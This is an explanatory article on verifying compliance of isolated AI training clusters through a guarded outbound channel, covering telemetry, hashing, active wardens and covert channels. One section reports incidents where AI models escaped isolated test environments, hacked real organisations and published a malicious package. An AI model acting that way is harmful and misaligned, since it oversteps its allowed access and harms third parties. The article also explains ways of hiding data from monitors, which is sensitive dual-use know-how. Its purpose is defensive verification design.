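# Auditing isolated AI training clusters through a controlled outbound channel

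## Isolated training clusters and why they are hard to audit

An AI training cluster is a group of computers built around specialised chips, with wiring fast enough for thousands of those chips to work on one model at the same time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. After training, the same cluster can use the model to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cluster, which is the equipment, from the data centre, which is the building around one or more clusters. The paper calls a cluster large-scale when it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips.

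Several jurisdictions already have binding rules on AI, and rival states may one day agree by treaty to limit what they train or deploy. In either case, someone has to check compliance. The operator, called the prover in technical papers, is the company or state that runs the cluster and makes claims about its use. The auditor, or verifier, is the regulator, independent body or foreign state that checks those claims. Some clusters have no ordinary internet connection, and future rules may require others to give theirs up, so evidence needs another way to reach a remote auditor. One family of proposals relies on a single guarded outbound channel that carries only measurements, fingerprints or verdicts.

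An auditor can learn only a limited amount from outside the cluster. The auditor could test the operator's public products, but Baker and colleagues note that this would miss any private deployment, that a dishonest operator might recognise the test queries and answer them differently, and that a model's behaviour does not reveal its training history. Inspecting the hardware also reveals little about how it is used. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, since the chips that train a medical model can later train a forbidden one.

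### Complete and partial isolation

An isolated cluster has no connection to the outside except links that someone deliberately controls. The strictest version is the air gap, with no data link at all. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes how a courier could still bring encrypted files to such a site, with the decryption key delivered separately. That may suit a cluster that trains one model for months, but it works very badly for one that answers customers all day. The looser version keeps one controlled way out, an egress gateway, which is the device or set of devices through which all outgoing data must pass.

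Harack and colleagues doubt that an air-gapped cluster is easier to audit than one with a controlled exit, even though it has no traffic to inspect. They write that cutting the cables is relatively easy, but ruling out every radio signal, sound and human courier is much harder, and they find it unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped facility. A controlled exit at least gives the auditor something to examine. The audit still depends on there being no second exit, and ensuring that requires control over staff and physical inspection of the site.

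Events in 2026 showed how long a second exit can go unnoticed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access, six involved break-ins at the real systems of three organisations. Each run was a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without Anthropic or the partner that built the exercises knowing.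 In one run the model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

The first search was also incomplete. In August Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, also from machines with internet access, and they included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found no other case of similar or worse severity. In July Anthropic had attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure, but by September it had concluded that the models discounted good evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believed that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The UK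 AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August, but it differs from these four because the model had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These were test environments, not training clusters, and they ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. They can't be used to estimate how often training clusters have stray connections, but they do show the limits of relying on a declaration of isolation. Anthropic believed that its test systems were offline, so if an auditor had asked for a signed statement, Anthropic would have given a false one in good faith. The January break-in stayed unknown for some seven months. Anthropic's list of things that would have helped includes checking every path to the internet before the tests began. That would not have been enough in OpenAI's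 case, where the opening came from a flaw that nobody knew about, so there is also a reason to keep recording what crosses the boundary while the machines run.

### What each side fears

The auditor's concern is that the operator may be hiding work on the cluster. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which the operator is a state working with all its domestic companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch to be an approved model doing a forbidden job, such as running a covert influence campaign, because the model and the code would pass any inspection and only the content of the requests would reveal the violation. Cankaya argues that a system that can catch this can also catch unapproved models and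 covert training.

The operator fears theft, and Cankaya assumes that the auditor, like the operator, may be a hostile state and may use the audit to steal weights, code and training data. The cluster also handles customers' requests, and the operator usually owes those customers confidentiality. Baker and colleagues consider it tolerable to tell an auditor where the clusters are, just as the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. They consider a full account of what a cluster does far more sensitive, because it would include the models and algorithms that the company's business depends on.

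Harack and colleagues call the result the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. It has no clean solution, but the standard of proof may be lower than it first appears. Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography, the covert adversary, who wants to cheat but only if nobody finds out. Such an operator holds back when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Random checks can then strongly deter cheating, because a single failed check exposes it. This doesn't work against an operator prepared to break the agreement openly. It is also less effective if the operator can blame each mismatch on a hardware fault, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure for distinguishing malfunctions from deliberate cheating.

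### Three questions for an audit

Suppose an operator declares that in June its cluster spent twenty days training one model and ten days serving another. An auditor following the framework of Baker and colleagues can ask whether the declaration is true, whether it is complete, and whether the work it describes complies with the rules.

Truth concerns whether the cluster trained the model the operator reported, using the reported data and code. An operator could carry out one training run and report a different, harmless one.

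Completeness concerns what the operator has left out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a method in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and the auditor verifies the entries. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. With 10,000 chips, a thirty-day month has 7.2 million chip-hours. If verified work explains 6.9 million of them, the operator has to show that the other 300,000 are too few. Completeness also depends on whether the operator has another cluster that it never declared. No channel out of a known cluster can settle that, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it outside the scope of their design. It requires tracking chips and visiting sites.

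To check compliance, an auditor assumes the declaration is accurate and determines whether the declared work was allowed. An operator may accurately report that it trained on prohibited biological data and hope that nobody looks. The auditor can only apply the rule as written, and Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule, such as a limit on the number of training operations, may miss the harm it was meant to prevent.

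A rational cheat targets whichever question the auditor is worst at answering, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole system to be roughly as strong as its weakest part. But they add that an operator might also spread violations over several parts, keeping each too small to notice.

### Traffic, taps, hashes and commitments

Most of the proposals rely on evidence gathered from cables, which carry two kinds of traffic. Boundary traffic, or north-south traffic, is data passing between the cluster and the outside world. Internal traffic, or east-west traffic, passes between machines inside the cluster.

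A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. It is similar to a second handset on a home telephone line, which lets another person hear the call without disturbing it.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. In practice, nobody can recover the data from its hash or find different data with the same hash. Two solicitors who each hold a copy of a 300-page contract can read their hashes to each other over the phone. If the hashes match, the contracts are identical. An eavesdropper learns none of the terms.

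A commitment is a hash that the operator hands over to bind itself to data it may have to produce later. It works like a sealed bid for a house, which the seller cannot read until the envelope is opened and the bidder cannot change after handing it over. In an audit, a challenge is a later demand that the operator produce the data behind a chosen hash.

Together, these tools let an auditor keep evidence without storing confidential information. The operator keeps the readable records and the auditor keeps their hashes. If the operator later alters a record, it will no longer match its hash.

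Tapping a cluster's internal traffic would give an auditor more information than tapping its boundary, because internal traffic contains the numbers that chips exchange while they compute. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, observes that training clusters shift the security problem from the boundary to extremely high-volume internal traffic, where conventional inspection is less useful. Harack and colleagues judge it impractical to log every exchange between AI chips, and suggest recording what enters and leaves larger units instead, such as a group of racks or the whole data centre.

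The boundary is therefore easier to monitor, but monitoring it has limits. Cankaya and colleagues state that taps at the boundary do not directly prevent hidden work inside the cluster, but make it hard to get the results out. Harack and colleagues add that an auditor who could inspect every byte at the boundary would still not know its full meaning, because an operator might hide information in digits that look like noise. A boundary record therefore provides only indirect evidence of completeness.

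### From chip snapshots to a gateway

The earliest of these designs relied on evidence from inside the chips. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, that developers keep training records to explain the snapshots to inspectors, and that governments monitor the chip supply so that nobody can build up an untracked stock. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart worked out how restricting the cables could help. If a set of, say, 128 chips has fast links between its own chips but only a very slow link to everything else, it can still serve text to users but cannot efficiently join a larger training run. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues made network taps one of six largely independent layers of verification and supplied the breakdown behind the audit questions above. That same month, Harack and colleagues described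 the "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross without the auditor noticing, and combined its commitments with a neutral data centre for checking the underlying records. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for the gateway itself, which hashes everything that enters or leaves and needs no processor that both sides trust.

There are practical reasons to move from on-chip mechanisms to separate devices in the network. Harack and colleagues expect new on-chip mechanisms to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware, and they know of no way to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They think network devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, but they acknowledge that many questions about the cost and difficulty of a large deployment remain open.

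Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs empirical validation. So far they have simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,500 times as much, although they point to earlier traffic-cleaning hardware that has worked at that speed. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes among the things the field still needs. They mention one pilot, in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI models, but it did not involve an audit channel on a training cluster.

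Recent laboratory work is also small in scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a different source of evidence, the electric current that a chip draws, and reports measurements from an NVIDIA H200 chip fitted with sensors. For the gateway, Cankaya and colleagues propose a first demonstration with one server running a model, one gateway device and one server for verification. They expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little.

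## What data the auditor receives, and what it gives away

The outbound channel could carry anything from complete records of a cluster's work to a single yes or no. Usually, the more the data is processed before it leaves, the less the auditor learns about the operator's business and the more the auditor has to trust the processing. The table lists the types of data from least to most processed.

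| Data sent | Audit question it helps with | What it reveals | How an operator could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Truth and compliance | Customers' requests, code, training data | Leave records out or invent them |
| Machine measurements | Truth, and part of completeness | Work schedules, outages, sometimes model structure | Alter the readings or disguise the work |
| Traffic volumes | A rough check on truth | Customer demand and its daily rhythm | Add meaningless traffic |
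| Hashes | None alone; truth and part of completeness after a challenge | Amount and timing of traffic, and short or predictable text | Bypass the gateway or hide results in permitted traffic |
| Verdict | Whichever question both sides agreed on | The answer and its date | Feed the check incomplete records |

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets two conditions for a good system. The auditor should be very likely to catch any evasion large enough to matter, and the monitoring should not make the facility less secure.

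### Raw records

Raw records include users' requests, the model's replies, training data and code. No other data in the table would let an auditor read the requests behind a covert influence campaign, but raw records also contain everything the operator is afraid of leaking. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore send the auditor only hashes. The readable data would go to an auditing environment, a sealed set of computers that examines confidential records and releases only an agreed result.

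Raw records are less reliable evidence than they appear, because an operator can leave out a week of logs or fabricate transcripts of conversations, and an auditor with nothing to compare them against may not notice.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to keep the most sensitive records private. They expect a model to produce much the same pattern of chip activity, or signature, whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity. Inspectors could examine the code and inputs of a harmless job, learn its signature, and later recognise that signature in a sensitive job without seeing its inputs. But they would struggle to tell a harmful request from a harmless one this way, because the two would have similar signatures. Scher and Thiergart are also unsure whether a model's signature would be similar on 16 chips and on 128.

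### Machine measurements

A chip's power draw, temperature, memory use and utilisation (how busy it is) depend on what it is computing. Training stands out because each step runs the model forwards to produce an output and then backwards to work out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass adds about twice as many operations as the forward pass takes, which increases the energy used.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how reliably a classifier could identify training from such signals. They recorded nine readings once a second through the monitoring software for NVIDIA's GPUs, the type of chip in most AI clusters. Their 1,404 runs totalled about 117 GPU-hours on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. The runs included training models with up to 70 billion weights, serving chatbots, mining cryptocurrency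 and rendering video.

The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a run is training. It was right 98.2% of the time, and almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training, so a flag can only be a reason to investigate further. If that rate held for single chips in a real cluster, each round of checks would flag about 300 chips for an honest operator with 10,000 chips serving users.

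Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds writing programs that disguised training, retraining the classifier to catch them, and looking for new weaknesses. This produced 20 families of disguise, including slowing the chip's clock, mixing training with inference, and imitating cryptocurrency mining. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they retrained it without one family at a time and tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers. Accuracy on the hardest disguised workloads ranged from 43% to 87%, and a determined cheat would look for the disguise at the bottom of that range.

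The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, but there is some evidence from a larger scale. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a 2023 study of Microsoft's cloud found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. An auditor may also want to confirm that declared training was training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* explores this on a single GPU, with a method that learns one class of work and tests whether new readings belong to it.

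All of this depends on genuine readings. Software on the operator's own machines collects them, so the operator could switch it off or substitute invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold against an operator who owns the hardware only if a hardware mechanism prevents both. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) avoids the operator's software by putting the auditor's own current probe on the power supply of a single GPU. The operator can still disguise training by changing what the GPU does. One method in the paper inserts small updates to an add-on part of the model into long stretches of inference, which hides the training but slows it down. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that both the GPU and its host computer may be untrustworthy. Its framework has the GPU perform special tasks, including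 one inspired by the puzzles that cryptocurrency miners solve, and uses timing and memory behaviour as signs of real activity.

Analysis of physical signals can reveal details of a model even when the signals contain no weights, training data or code. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because they contain none of these, but their paper cites work from 2022 in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. *Flop around and find out LLM training workload size*, which estimates the size of a training run from power and utilisation, cites another study in which heat and power signals, combined with assumptions about the model's architecture, revealed information about its weights.

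How much leaks probably depends on how detailed the readings are. Rahman and Tajdari sampled once a second, whereas *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites current traces sampled ten million times a second. Finer readings make it harder to disguise the work, but they also give a hostile auditor more to analyse.

### Why temperatures must be few and coarse

An auditor can check a model's reply by re-execution, running the declared computation again and comparing the output. Re-execution cannot confirm a temperature reading, because temperature depends on the air in the room, the fans and the activity of neighbouring chips. An operator could therefore change the last digits of a reading with little risk and use them as a covert channel, a way to pass information without it being recorded as communication. Diagnostics of this kind normally go to engineers outside the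 cluster, so they could carry the results of hidden work out of it. A tampered device inside the cluster could also leak the operator's secrets by hiding them in readings meant for the auditor.

Suppose 100,000 chips each report their temperature every second, to a hundredth of a degree. If the operator can set the two decimal digits freely, each reading carries one of 100 values, or about 6.6 bits. The chips could send out about 7 gigabytes a day, enough for a small language model. Now suppose the cluster reports one average temperature an hour, rounded to the nearest five degrees. Over a 40-degree range, that leaves about eight possible values, or three bits an hour. The operator could then send out only about nine bytes of hidden data a day, or about nine letters of text.

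Cankaya and colleagues address this problem with rules, because their gateway cannot distinguish a true temperature from an altered one. They think such a rule is easy to enforce. The gateway hashes the readings along with everything else, which allows a later check for too many temperatures, fan speeds, power figures or precise timestamps.

Coarse readings would be of little use to Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which relies partly on how the signals rise and fall over seconds. One solution is to run the classifier on the operator's side of the channel, on equipment that both sides can check, and send out only its result.

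### Traffic volumes

The auditor could also receive only the number of bytes that leave the cluster and compare it with what the operator says the chips are doing. Cankaya and colleagues assume a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At about 200 bytes per token, including its packaging, the cluster would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. If the operator declared that all the chips were busy serving users but only half that volume came out, the auditor could reasonably ask what the other chips were doing.

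The operator could close the gap with meaningless traffic. Volumes vary even among honest operators, because a service that puts several tokens in each packet sends far fewer bytes for the same work. A total would also miss the export of a forbidden model, since a one-terabyte model equals 25 seconds of this traffic, or about 0.001% of a month's total. The total is even less informative for a training cluster, because most of the traffic stays inside and low traffic across the boundary would fit a forbidden run as well as a declared one.

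Totals contain no customer's words, but hourly figures would still show a rival when demand peaks and when the service fails.

### Hashes

A gateway can hash traffic as it passes and send the auditor only the hashes. These become evidence only once the auditor issues a challenge.

Hashes can still reveal the operator's data. An auditor can't reverse a hash, but can guess the original text, hash the guess and see whether it matches. Cankaya and colleagues analyze this danger, known as a dictionary attack. A typical language model chooses from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the auditor could compute every possible hash in advance, look up each hash the operator sent and recover the full text of every reply.

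Longer stretches of text are much harder to guess. A specialised chip can try 200 trillion hashes a second, which over a month gives:

2 × 10^14 guesses a second × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^20 guesses

A sequence of n arbitrary tokens has (2 × 10^5)^n possible versions, so one chip guessing for a month can recover about 3.9 tokens. A thousand chips would raise this only to 4.5. Real sentences are more predictable. If the auditor needs to try only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position, there are 1,000^n versions, and one chip can recover about seven tokens in a month. Cankaya and colleagues took the chip's guessing speed from Bitcoin mining and expect a chip built for this attack to be 10 to 100 times slower, so their figures overstate what the attacker could recover.

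The proposed remedy is to hash more text at once. The operator could put at least ten tokens in each package, which users would hardly notice, or the gateway could compute each hash over 100 packets. Ten tokens with 1,000 likely choices each have 10^30 possible combinations, and the chip in the example would need about 160 million years to try them all.

Hashing a longer piece of text protects it better only if the text is unpredictable. If a model gives thousands of users the same stock refusal, an auditor can try the whole sentence as one guess. A hash that covers parts of several users' replies gives better protection, because the auditor has to guess all the parts in the right order.

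Cankaya and colleagues also say the attack may never arise, because the hashed data includes details such as the time of each reply, and an auditor who doesn't know them cannot reproduce the hash even with the right words. They still take the threat seriously because future formats may leave such details out, perhaps to save storage. Relying on these details also conflicts with the rule on temperatures. Precise timestamps and random numbers make a hash hard to guess because nobody can predict them, but that also makes them good places to hide a message. Hashing longer stretches avoids this conflict, so it looks like the better protection.

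If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the auditor can work out the traffic volume by counting the hashes it receives, even if nobody can guess them.

### Verdicts

A verdict is the result of a check that the auditor does not see. In *If you can't trust then verify*, the auditing computer releases only a signed message stating that a question and its answer complied with the treaty and that the input files reproduced the recorded hash. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a language model that examines private data inside a protected area of a chip and releases as little as one bit, a yes or a no. Fixed code filters the output so that no more than one bit can leave in each run, however the model behaves.

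Unlike measurements and unopened hashes, a verdict can therefore cover the content of requests while still revealing very little. But the limit applies to each run, and the auditor learns more with each answer. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one number from a million, which is enough to find the length of a two-year training run to within about a minute. The operator is protected by controlling which questions are asked, and in the auditor-in-a-box scheme both sides sign the exact steps before anything runs.

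An operator who cannot tamper with the check can still withhold records from it. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* acknowledges that such a check does not, by default, show that the records are complete. It suggests giving an outside evaluator broad access to the company to set up the checks and return periodically to make sure the checks are still connected to the working systems. That brings back some of the human access that a remote channel was meant to avoid.

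If a bare verdict is wrong, the auditor also has little information with which to correct it. Under the same scheme, an operator can respond to a false alarm by correcting the data that caused it or proposing a second question whose answer would resolve it. For example, if the check flagged the name of a public figure, the operator could show that it was the internal name of a product. The appeal also takes place inside the protected area, so neither side can use it to extract more information. A prototype runs the whole procedure, but nobody has yet made a serious attempt to break it, and anyone can log in to the demonstration as both parties.

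An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors here. Both sides can read every byte of the code and confirm that it keeps and sends only what the job requires, but nobody can get the same assurance about an inspector's memory.

### What narrow data reveals in combination

Code that retains none of its inputs still has to release an output, and a hostile auditor can collect outputs for years. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the security outlet War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that even narrow compliance data can expose strategic secrets. Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computing before it begins. The same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so evidence about the declared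 run may also be evidence about the cluster's other work.

Daley argues that the auditor's data gives away more as it accumulates. A series of summary reports may show how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and patterns of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival can combine these with satellite images and data on power consumption, hiring, publications and supply chains to estimate when the next model is due or how fast the country could mobilise its chips. AI makes such analysis easier, and the operator also has to consider what future systems might infer from data that the auditor stores today.

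Daley derives from this a requirement called filterability. It must be technically and institutionally possible to separate the compliance claim from everything else, and the inspected side must be able to verify what the inspecting side collected, kept and disclosed. Daley considers it a matter of conjecture whether monitoring of advanced AI clusters can meet this requirement against a hostile state.

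Raw records clearly fail the test. Detailed machine measurements also fail, because the power curve that shows a cluster was training also shows when the run started, when it crashed and how long the repair took. A monthly traffic total hides most of that, but an operator can pad it so easily that it reveals hardly anything about compliance.

Hashes protect content much better, and the protection should last. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip a thousand times faster would recover only about one more predictable token. Their design also gives the operator a copy of every hash sent to the auditor, so the operator can verify what the auditor collected. The design cannot limit how long the auditor keeps the hashes, because later challenges depend on them. The number and timing of the hashes may still reveal how busy the cluster was, though hashing at fixed intervals, instead of after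 a fixed number of packets, would hide some of this.

Verdicts come closest to meeting Daley's requirement, although their dates can give information away. If the auditor receives one after every training run, a rival can count the runs and measure the gaps between them. Sending one verdict a week, whether or not anything happened, would hide both but could delay a warning by up to a week, and the treaty Daley imagines is meant to provide early warning. The treaty would also require each side to announce its largest runs in advance, so no choice of data for the channel can keep the schedule of those runs secret.

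## How a gateway records everything that enters and leaves

Hashes are useful to an auditor only if a device computes them for every cable that leaves the cluster and no other information leaves alongside the hashed data. Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device to meet both conditions. It hashes the contents of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and overwrites the parts of each packet that nobody could check afterwards.

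Each packet has a payload and a header. The payload holds content, such as a customer's question, part of a model's answer or a piece of a file. The header holds the addresses and reference numbers that computers need to deliver the packet. Operators can store payloads and produce them when the auditor asks, but they rarely keep headers for long. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that losing a single random number from a header would make a hash of the whole packet impossible to reproduce. Many header values are also arbitrary, so even a perfect copy would not show whether the operator had chosen them to encode a message. The device therefore hashes only the payload and replaces the arbitrary values in the header.

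### Following a request through the device

Suppose a customer asks a model to translate a letter. The request reaches the data centre encrypted, through a router that marks the site's physical boundary. Just inside, a front-end server decrypts it. Cankaya and colleagues place their device directly behind this server, before the internal network that distributes requests to the chips, so the device receives readable data.

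The packet first passes through an active warden, a component that rewrites and re-times network traffic so that a sender cannot hide messages in the values and timing it is free to choose. The warden replaces the arbitrary header values with random ones and sets any padding to zero. Padding is filler that brings a short packet up to the minimum length, and researchers showed in 2013 that it can carry secret text.

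The warden then holds the packet in a buffer and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise send ones and zeros as long and short gaps between packets. The warden also receives the light signal and sends out a fresh one, which removes any message hidden in the light itself, for example in its polarisation. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, holding 10 milliseconds of traffic takes 125 megabytes of memory, enough for about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. A model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. If the buffer delays every packet equally, the customer waits slightly longer for the first word and then receives the rest at the usual pace.

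A separate processor hashes the payload, usually together with the payloads of neighbouring packets, and sends the hash to the auditor over a dedicated fibre and an identical copy to the operator. The packet continues to the server that runs the model, and the translation returns by the same route. The device can hash a packet before or after rewriting it, because the hash covers only the payload and the warden changes only the header and the timing.

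A large cluster would probably need many such devices. Cankaya and colleagues suggest one for each group of several thousand chips, so that each device has fewer connections to track. They cite Google's Espresso network, which spreads this kind of packet processing over many ordinary servers.

### The active warden

Cankaya and colleagues trace the idea to a 1984 paper by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. In Simmons's puzzle, two prisoners planning an escape have to hide the plan in innocent-looking text because a warden reads every message they exchange. A warden who only reads the messages may miss the plan, but an active warden also rewords each one, which destroys any code that depended on the exact wording.

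Fisk and colleagues built a software active warden for internet traffic in 2003. In 2020, Xing, Kang and Chen of Rice University used a programmable network switch to build NetWarden, the fast traffic-cleaning hardware mentioned earlier. They showed that a switch has enough memory to track 200,000 connections at once. Cankaya considers NetWarden the most advanced active warden so far.

Such a device is necessary because information can be hidden in details such as port numbers, which computers use to match each packet to a connection. When a cluster opens a connection, perhaps to fetch a dataset, its software typically picks a port between 32,768 and 60,999. That gives 28,232 choices, so each new connection can carry almost 15 bits of hidden information, nearly two letters of text. Outsiders can also send messages into the cluster this way. A customer who chooses port 5000 or 5001 for each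 request sends one bit per request, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second.

The warden replaces the chosen port with a random one and records both numbers in a table. When a reply reaches the random port, the warden looks up the original and restores it. It also checks that the answering computer replies from the port that received the request, because the computer could otherwise send information through its choice of port. The warden keeps separate tables for connections that the cluster opens and connections that outsiders open.

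TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, requires more work. It numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can put packets in order, and it starts from an arbitrary number. Suppose the cluster starts at 5,000 and the warden changes this to 82,000. For the rest of the connection, the warden has to add 77,000 to every sequence number going out and subtract 77,000 from every acknowledgement coming back, or the two computers will disagree about which bytes have arrived. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection, so 200,000 connections would need only 40 megabytes.

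### Choosing random values by coin flip

When the warden replaces arbitrary values, the replacements have to be random, so somebody has to generate them. Replacing every value according to a fixed rule would close the channel completely, but it would also make connections predictable, and an attacker who can predict TCP's starting number can forge packets and take over a connection.

Neither the operator nor the auditor can safely supply the random numbers alone. The operator could substitute encrypted pieces of a model, which an accomplice outside could read from the headers. The auditor could smuggle out the operator's secrets the same way, because the device handles readable traffic. This problem did not arise for earlier wardens, because their designers assumed that a single party owned and trusted the device.

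Cankaya and colleagues solve it with a coin-flip protocol, in which each side brings its own number generator. Suppose the operator's generator picks 1011 and the auditor's picks 0110. Each first hands over a commitment to its number. Once both have done so, they reveal the numbers, check them against the commitments, and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ:

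| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Operator's number | 1011 |
| Auditor's number | 0110 |
| Result | 1101, or 13 |

Without commitments, whoever revealed a number last could dictate the result. An operator who saw 0110 and wanted 0001 would answer 0111. Commitments force the operator to choose before seeing the auditor's number. If the auditor's generator is equally likely to produce any of the sixteen possible numbers, then all sixteen results are equally likely too, whatever the operator picked. The same is true with the roles swapped, so each side needs to trust only its own generator.

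Four-bit numbers are too short for real use, because anyone could hash all sixteen and see which one matched the commitment. Real devices would commit to long lists of numbers. The gateway prepares the results in bulk before the packets arrive and uses them in strict order, so packets don't wait for a coin flip and nobody can choose which value goes into which packet. Both sides watch the rewritten traffic through optical splitters, passive glass parts that copy the light in a fibre, and confirm that the warden used the next value on the list. One side could still withhold its generator's number after seeing that it would produce an unwelcome result, but the other side would notice.

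### What has to hold outside the device

The record is complete only if every link between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway. This is easiest to arrange at the boundary because, as Cankaya notes, only a few fibres leave the building, and the network that connects the data centre to its customers, which can be very complicated, lies entirely beyond them. If the operator also keeps different kinds of traffic on separate cables, there are fewer paths to cover, and a cable's position is better evidence of what it carries than an address in a header.

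Someone also has to watch the site, because the device cannot detect a cable that bypasses it. In the working draft described earlier, Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, and everyone who enters, including which equipment they touch. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds from the servers and send the auditor only an alarm. Cankaya and colleagues treat this physical security as a requirement of their design but do not try to solve it.

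The operator must also store everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. An operator who loses the data behind a hash fails the challenge, even if the loss was an accident.

Besides storing the records, the operator has to know which ones belong to which hash. Suppose the device computes one hash for every 150 outgoing packets, and each packet carries one token. If a 120-token reply goes out, followed by a 70-token reply, the first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash. To answer a challenge to the first hash, the operator has to retrieve both requests and both replies, and know where the second reply was cut. The operator can keep an index of which records each hash covers because the rule for grouping packets is public and the device sends back a copy of every hash.

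The size of the group is a compromise between storage and re-execution. If the device hashed every packet separately, the auditor would have to store an enormous number of hashes, but each challenge would require very little re-execution. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computation.

### When traffic stays encrypted

Sources differ on how much boundary traffic is encrypted. Cankaya writes that AI providers usually remove the customer's encryption at servers closer to the customer, so traffic often reaches the data centre unencrypted. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to arrive encrypted, because large operators encrypt traffic between their own sites. If the traffic is encrypted, the gateway has to sit behind the server that decrypts it, and that server counts as part of the outside world.

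Some operators keep traffic encrypted all the way to the machines that run the model. In that case, the gateway hashes the encrypted data, and the warden can rewrite only the header fields that remain readable. The operator stores each session's key with the readable text. If the auditor later challenges a hash, the operator gives the key to the auditing environment, which decrypts the recorded traffic. Handing over old keys does not expose live traffic, because those keys are no longer in use.

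A key is also a long string of arbitrary bits, so an operator who chose it freely could hide a message in it. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating keys in advance with the same coin-flip protocol used for the header values.

This approach fails if the operator never has the key. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides data from the machine's owner, can create a session key and delete it afterwards. Neither the operator nor the chip's manufacturer could then decrypt the recorded traffic. Cankaya describes two ways around this. The parties could ban such encryption on monitored links, but that would remove a protection against dishonest operators. Alternatively, the tap could decrypt and re-encrypt passing traffic, which would make the tap more complex and probably slower.

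In April 2026, Cankaya considered encrypted traffic inside clusters an exception. NVIDIA was moving towards protected areas that span its processors and the links between them, but chips from Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the connections between them. If the rest of the industry follows NVIDIA, gateways will have to handle traffic encrypted with keys that operators cannot produce.

### How much the operator has to store

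For their storage estimate, Cankaya and colleagues return to the cluster in their traffic example, whose 100,000 chips produce 2,000 tokens a second each, or 200 million in total. They base the speed on figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported about 14,800 tokens a second from a server with eight chips of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Nearly all of the 200 bytes sent for each token is packaging, such as the model's name and the time of the reply. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, this gives:

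2 × 10^8 tokens a second × 200 bytes × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes

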